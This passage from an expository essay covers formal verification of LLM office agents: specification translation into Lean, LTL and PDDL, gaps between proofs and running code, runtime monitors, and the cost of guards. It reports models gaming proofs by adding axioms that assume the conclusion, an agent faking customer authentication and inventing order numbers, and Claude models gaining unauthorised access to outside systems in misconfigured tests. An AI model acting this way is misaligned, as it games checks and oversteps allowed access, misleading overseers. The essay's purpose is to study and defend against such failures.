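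Feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but it raised the share judged faithful by only 27.2. Nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were therefore judged unfaithful.

As with PDDL, newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and the same share from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own translations. Both newer models had one attempt and no tools. Two LLMs then reviewed their 54 rejected translations, classed only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to errors by the judge. The newer models' true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 83%, but nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

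An LLM that writes both the statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing the statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic puzzles in Lean. When the models wrote everything in one pass, 87% to 99% of the output compiled, and the study found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

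Separating translation from proof revealed two problems. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, most often by assuming the conclusion. Comparing the axioms before and after that stage detects this. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise, which the comparison cannot detect. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, and then used that reading.

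For the office agent, the equivalent of GPT-5's shortcut would be to assume as an axiom that the owner gives approval before every outside message. The ordering property would then follow even without a guard. It is therefore safer to settle the specification and axioms before searching for a proof, and to have someone other than the prover review them.

### Does the target logic change the error rate?

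The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025), which gave seven LLMs the same logic puzzles to translate into four notations. Solvers then worked out the answers. Averaged over two sets of puzzles, the shares answered correctly were:

| Notation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pyke, a language of if-then rules | 45.8% |
| Answer Set Programming | 53.9% |
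| First-order logic, in the syntax of the Python library NLTK | 60.4% |
| First-order logic, in standard symbols | 65.3% |

The last two rows are the same logic written differently, so notation alone may account for a few points. The ranking also depends on the LLM. Answer Set Programming came last for Llama-8B, with 6.8%, and first for DeepSeek-R1, with 88.8%. These scores count correct answers, which a faulty translation can still produce.

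Beiser and colleagues did not include temporal logic, PDDL or Lean, and no published experiment seems to have given the same LLM the same requirements to translate into all three. The separate results are hard to compare because the tasks and judges differ:

| Target | LLM | Judged correct | How judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL problems | GPT-4o | 24.8% | equivalence algorithm |
| PDDL problems | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.7 | 93–98%; 100% | the same algorithm |
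| LTL | GPT-4o | 8.3–14.7% | semantic equivalence |
| Lean | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 21% | GPT-5.2 |
| Lean | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 83% each | GPT-5.2 |

Newer models raised the score by more than 60 percentage points for both PDDL and Lean. In the controlled comparison, the best and worst notations differed by about 20 points on average. The choice of LLM therefore seems to matter more than the choice of logic, though the evidence does not show whether the logic still matters with the best current models.

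### Small logics or the owner's own concepts

Greenman and colleagues found that trained people misread LTL even though it has only a handful of operators. This weakens the claim that small logics are easy to read, which some people give, along with auditability, as a reason to write specifications in them.

The claim about auditing is stronger, because an algorithm can decide whether two LTL formulas over the same propositions agree on every run and, if not, return a run on which they differ. For the U and W versions of the ordering property, it could return the run in which the agent reads the salary file and no approval ever comes. The owner can say whether that run is acceptable without reading either formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses this equivalence check to score LLM translations into LTL.

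This test is not available for richer logics. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted Lean translations of the same statements and tried to prove each pair equivalent. They proved 113 pairs equivalent and could not resolve the other 70. Aruta and colleagues used an LLM to judge translations into ATL, partly because two correct formulas may use different names for the players and propositions. LTL has the same problem unless the names are fixed in advance.

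The opposing view is that a specification should keep the owner's own concepts, such as files, recipients and approvals. Propositional LTL reduces these to labels like readconf, and code outside the formula determines what each label means. The vacuous ordering formula went wrong in exactly that code. In higher-order logic, the definition can be part of the specification:

```
readconf i  =  ∃f ( action i = read f  ∧  Confidential f )
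```

A reviewer can now see that the formula depends on the predicate Confidential, and can ask who marks files as confidential. Quantifiers also keep the recipient property close to the owner's sentence, because "that same recipient" becomes a repeated variable r.

A reviewer has to understand every definition the statement uses, including those from a library, because a familiar name can hide a surprising convention, as the zero inverse shows. Something similar could happen with "the most recently approved recipient", which needs a value even when the list of approved recipients is empty. If a library returned some default person, the specification might permit messages to someone the owner never approved.

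LTL seems the better choice for the ordering property, provided that someone reviews the code behind the five labels as carefully as the formula. Propositional LTL cannot be used for secrecy, or for the recipient property when the number of recipients is unlimited. Where both kinds of formula are possible, one can state the property in higher-order logic for the owner to review, give a model checker the LTL version, and prove that the LTL version implies the higher-order one. That proof would fail if a mistake made the LTL formula too weak, and the owner would have only one formula to compare with the original sentence.

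## Whether the proof holds of the running agent

Suppose the owner has a formula free of translation errors and a proof that the office agent's model satisfies it. The proof is about the model, but the owner runs a program, with tools and labels that other people supplied. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proved claim to hold of this running system, but that the proof does not show to be correct. For the office agent, it includes the mail tool, the file labels, the compiler and the network settings.

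A proof can fail to hold of the running agent because of a *semantic mismatch*, which here means a difference between what the model describes and what the agent does. Some mismatches can cause this failure in any logic. Others come from simplifications that a particular foundation makes convenient, and a careful user can avoid those.

### Mismatches that every foundation shares

In the model, text leaves the office only through `send`. A real agent might also have a web browser, and if it requests a page whose address contains the director's salary, whoever runs the site receives the figure. Text can also leave through a shared folder that syncs to a supplier's computer. No logic reveals such an omission, because every proof starts from a list of actions that someone wrote. In Lean, where `send` requires evidence, a `fetch` function requires it only if its author specified that.

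It helps to run the agent where the guard controls the only connection to the outside. The model then only has to cover what the guard can pass on, not everything a tool might try. This replaces many assumptions about tools with one assumption about isolation.

The model also takes some facts as given, such as which files are confidential, and a proof about the agent's decisions given its beliefs does not check them. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service test in which the simulated customer did not want to give identifying details. The agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent then completed the task. If "authenticated" means that the lookup tool returned an account, this run satisfies the rule "change nothing before the customer is authenticated".

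Rules about the past are especially vulnerable to recording errors, because one wrong record can affect every later decision. Kekatos and colleagues tested monitors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, which publishes about 36,700, and on STAC's 483 recorded attack chains. They concluded that rules about the past cannot work without reliable records of where data came from and what the agent did.

Assumptions about isolation can be false too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

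If someone had proved beforehand that nothing Claude did in these tests could affect an outsider, the proof would have needed the premise that the test network was closed. If the network was open, even a valid proof would have offered no protection. The premise has to be checked on the network itself, for example by a program that keeps trying to reach an outside server and stops the test if it succeeds.

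Even the search for incidents depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which runs were isolated from the internet. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found the three incidents that *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July. Claude turned out to have also had access in other transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

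### A guard written as a precondition

In the situation calculus, the earlier proof kept the guard in the agent's program and made Poss(send(m, r), s) always true. It is tempting to write the guard as a precondition axiom instead:

```
Poss(send(m, r), s)  ↔  ¬Outside(r) ∨ (¬Flag(s) ∧ Approved(r, s))
```

A history is *executable* if every action in it was possible when it happened. The usual induction proves that no executable history contains a breach. But the proof does not use the agent's program, so the theorem also applies to an agent without any guard. Suppose such an agent reads the salary file and then asks the mail tool to write to the bank. This request is impossible under the axiom, but the mail tool still delivers the message.

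The proof works only if "possible" means "the tool will do it", but in the axiom it means "the rules allow it". The theorem is true of an office whose mail tool refuses forbidden messages, but the mail tool in this office doesn't refuse them.

Software that goes on reasoning after the breach can also run into a contradiction. If it records that the history with the forbidden message happened, it has to treat that history as executable, but the axiom implies that it isn't. The software could then derive anything, including that the agent may send more messages.

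The remedy is to use two predicates:

```
Poss(send(m, r), s)       ↔  true
Permitted(send(m, r), s)  ↔  ¬Outside(r) ∨ (¬Flag(s) ∧ Approved(r, s))
```

One must then prove that the agent's program performs only permitted actions. This proof fails if the guard is missing. It is also worth testing the deployed system by raising the flag, trying to write to an outside test address, and checking that nothing arrives.

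Similar mistakes are possible elsewhere. Lean's type of actions excludes forbidden messages, which protects the owner only if every real message passes through `check`. A game for ATL can omit a move the real agent has. The mistake is probably easiest to make in the situation calculus, because every action needs a precondition axiom anyway. Putting the guard there is sometimes justified, as in the bounded version of the office agent, but the result then depends on real code that refuses the message.

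### Finite counters, single steps and unlimited numbers

Model checking needs a finite model, which encourages people to simplify. Discarding the approved list only added runs, but some simplifications remove them. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe a model of NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled a spacecraft in 1999. The agent's tasks used a counter to detect new events, and the model kept this count modulo 3 to stay small.

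Suppose a task has stored the count 0 and three events then arrive. The real counter is now at 3, so the task detects the change and continues. In the model, the counter is back at 0, so the task goes to sleep. The model therefore omits the run in which the task continues, and any error that occurs only in that run. Havelund and colleagues point out that nobody had proved this simplification safe.

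They later built a tool that replaces the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the task's number equals the event's number". An automatic prover works out how each statement in the program changes these facts. When the prover can't determine whether a fact is true, the reduced program tries both values, so it still covers every run of the original.

Action-based models also treat each action as a single step. In every version of the office agent so far, reading a confidential file and raising the flag happen together, but real code does one and then the other. Suppose the agent saves its state to disk so that it can restart, and the computer crashes after the agent has read the salary file but before it has saved the raised flag. After the restart, the LLM's saved conversation contains the salaries but the flag is down, so the guard will let the agent write to any approved outsider.

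The code can avoid this by saving the raised flag before it opens the file. A crash in between then leaves the flag up though the agent is not blocked. The owner has to give an unnecessary approval, but nothing leaks. The invariant weakens from "the flag is up exactly when the agent is blocked" to "if the agent is blocked, the flag is up", which is enough for the proof when the agent sends a message.

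Higher-order logic and dependent type theory make it easy to reason about numbers without an upper limit, but processors use fixed-size numbers, which wrap around when they exceed their maximum. Suppose a guard enforces a budget of 100 euros by checking that spent + cost ≤ 100, and stores amounts in 8 bits, whose maximum is 255. If 60 euros have been spent and the agent proposes a payment of 200, the sum of 260 wraps around to 4, and the guard approves the payment. A theorem about the same check on natural numbers is still true, but it doesn't describe this guard. Verus avoids this mismatch by making the programmer rule out such overflows.

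### What went wrong in systems with proofs

The Remote Agent is only partly a fair example of a verified system that failed, though people sometimes cite it as one. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues modelled part of its Executive, the component that carries out plans, and checked the model with the model checker SPIN. Turning about 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. Checking took about one more week, with each SPIN run lasting at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, four of which involved unexpected interleavings of concurrent tasks.

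One error was in a task that checks whether any new event has occurred and, if not, goes to sleep until the next one. If an event arrives after the check but before the task is asleep, the task misses it. Havelund and colleagues suggested fixing this by making the check and the wait a single uninterruptible step.

In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. It met 70% of its objectives in less than a day, and then the Executive stopped. One task had missed an event in exactly this way, which left it and another task each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never triggered the deadlock. The team met the remaining objectives in a second run later that week.

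The faulty code was in a part of the Executive that programmers wrote after the 1997 check ended, so no proof turned out to be false. The model checker had found this type of error in the older code, but nobody ran it on the new code. After the flight, Havelund and colleagues found the deadlock in a weekend without knowing beforehand where it was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines by eye, partly because the pattern looked familiar, and built a small model in about two hours. An agent whose code changes every week needs a new check after each change.

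Proofs of actual code leave fewer gaps of this kind. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that store data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
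| Verification tools | 3 | an operating-system signal could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid carrying out a duplicated request twice |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | – |

Protocols are the hardest part to get right, and unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol bugs, and found none in the protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. However, the systems were research prototypes, and their connecting code was probably less polished than a product's.

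Three of the 11 bugs came from assuming that a crash cannot leave a disk operation partly done. Another was in code that Verdi had generated from a verified definition. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, so it ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The definition was mathematically correct, but the proof did not model memory.

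The buggy code was a tiny part of the trusted base, typically a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In the office agent, the corresponding parts are the code that parses the LLM's tool calls, reads file labels and saves the flag.

Recent experience with Lean is similar. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In April 2026, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested the program by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Claude did not know the program was verified. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

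Claude found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file can list the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own use, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes for data that could be far larger. Claude also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

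The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but the theorem may not be the main reason for it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas fuzzers mostly supply damaged files. Lean also prevents many memory faults in any program written in it, including programs with no proofs.

### A compiler that disagreed with the logic

The compiled code of a Lean function can differ from the logical definition that the kernel uses in proofs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits reported such a difference in a function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an extremely high position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

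This is how the very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem worked. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom, proved that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel correctly checked a derivation from a false axiom. If the user has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on, the false one appears alongside the three standard ones. Anyone who avoids `native_decide` or checks this list is safe from the bogus proof.

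Suppose the office agent's guard used this function to cut the company name out of an email address. A proof about the guard would use the logical definition, need no extra axiom and pass every check, but the agent would run the compiled version. The extreme position makes an accident unlikely here, but a list of axioms cannot reveal this kind of fault. Lean's developers encourage independent versions of the kernel because disagreements between them expose bugs, but these versions would not reveal it either.

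SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to add privacy-protecting noise to data, has its own program for turning Lean definitions into deployable code. Its trusted base therefore includes that program instead of Lean's compiler.

### Connecting the model to the code

A *refinement proof* links a program to a model by mapping each program state to a model state and showing that every program step either matches a model step or leaves the model state unchanged. Every run of the program then corresponds to a run of the model, so the ordering and recipient properties proved for the model also hold for the program.

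The response property needs a separate argument, because a program could keep taking steps forever that leave the model's state unchanged. The veto property can also fail, for example if the program treats an hour of silence from the owner as approval. Each such approval matches an approve action in the model, but the real owner can no longer hold messages back by waiting.

IronFleet used refinement and had fewer unverified components than Verdi and Chapar. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its connecting code but did find bugs in its specification and its verification tools. Refinement takes a lot of work and still leaves some layer unverified, usually the compiler or the operating system.

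*Differential testing* takes less work. Amazon uses it for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar's developers proved theorems about a model in Lean and wrote the production version separately in Rust. They give both versions the same randomly generated rules and requests and check whether their answers differ. They reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs, and that differential testing and other random testing had exposed another 21. This method would suit the office agent's guard, since the guard's decisions depend only on a flag, a list and one proposed message.

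Testing cannot show that two programs always agree. If 100,000 independent random tests find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs drawn the same way. This bound does not apply to an attacker's inputs, because an attacker does not choose them at random. Ordinary random tests would probably also miss Lean's string fault, because they would rarely use a position that high.

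Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 for cars, trains and other machines whose models include physical motion. It derives a monitor from a verified model. While the system runs, the monitor compares each observed step with the steps the model allows. As long as the measurements are accurate and every step fits, the safety theorem covers what has happened so far. If a step does not fit, the system switches to a fallback, such as braking.

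For the office agent, such a monitor could check that the flag is up each time the agent reads a confidential file, and that answering a request changes neither the flag nor the approved list. It could also compare the mail server's log with the agent's record of sent messages. A message found only in the server's log would mean that something had bypassed the guard. The monitor would still miss a leak through the web browser, since that leaves no trace in the mail log.

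A monitor can check the agent's decision in advance, but it can check the world's response only afterwards. When a car no longer behaves as its model predicts, it may still have room to brake, but nobody can recall a delivered message. For LLM agents, *Soteria* tests each tool's precondition before a call and its postcondition afterwards. If the postcondition fails, it stops the task, because the plan it verified relied on a wrong description of the tool.

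### Trust points in SWE-Proof

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to connect proofs to ordinary software. They gave each of the 500 real programming issues in SWE-bench Verified a formal specification, a verified implementation and an equivalent change to the original Python code. They wanted to be able to conclude from the verified implementation that the Python change resolves the issue.

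Two steps in this argument have no proof:

- The verified code calls existing functions that nobody has verified, so the proof uses axioms about them. For example, one axiom states that a plotting function in a certain mode returns all its points in order.
- The proof concerns code in a verifier's language, usually not the Python that runs.

Ma and colleagues call these *trust points* and audit them. They test each axiom by running the real function on random and deliberately awkward inputs, and reject the axiom if they find a single violation. To compare the verified implementation with the Python code, they run both on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Where they cannot run the verifier's language, an LLM first translates the verified implementation into Python, a step they describe as the weakest link. LLM auditors also review each difference between the two versions.

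Verification catches mistakes that tests miss. Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced changes that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. That fell to 58.2% when the changes also had to survive a search for inputs on which they behaved differently from the known correct ones. With a correct formal specification, Claude passed the tests for about 95% of the issues, and nearly all of these solutions also passed verification and the comparison with the Python code. When Claude had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

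Ma and colleagues state that their overall claim is "not a proof", since the audits only provide evidence. They also publish that evidence so that others can challenge it. An owner could do the same for the office agent by listing every trust point, such as "only the guard can reach the network", with the test that supports it and the date that test was last run.

### What blocking costs

Even if the proof holds of the running agent, the guard may stop the agent from getting anything done. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax*. Their evidence is the study mentioned earlier, in which the guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly.

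*The Verifier Tax*, by Sah and colleagues, covers 2,970 customer-service episodes with two small open models. The verifier was an LLM that read the policy, not a formal monitor. After three rejections in a row it let the action through, though this happened in only 28 episodes. With one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant tool calls.

Safe success was already near zero without the verifier:

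| Model and domain | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Tokens with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

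The arrows run from the plain agent to the agent with a planning step and a policy verifier. Blocking therefore did not cause the low rates of safe success. The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The verifier also missed many violations. Nearly all the retail tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed under its supervision still involved one, usually an invented customer or order number. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that compares each number with what earlier tool calls returned, which could catch these.

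*Soteria* provides some newer evidence with stronger models and a formal monitor. Before acting, the LLM writes a plan, which Dafny checks against the rules. If the monitor later blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan. The comparison covers 207 tasks and counts a task as a success only if the agent broke no rule:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | No guard | Best other guard | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
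| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with files and documents) | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The monitor itself seems to help. On the airline tasks, adding it to verified plans raised safe success from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. No run with Soteria broke a rule, but as with Agent-C, the test used the monitor's own rules. Soteria also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus to $0.80, from $0.32 without a guard.

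On Toolathlon, Soteria also reduced the share of tasks that Opus completed, from 30.2% without a guard (counting tasks in which it broke a rule) to 18.6%. Whether the owner should mind depends on the rules. One rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and an owner might sometimes prefer a finished document that the agent hadn't read back to no document at all.
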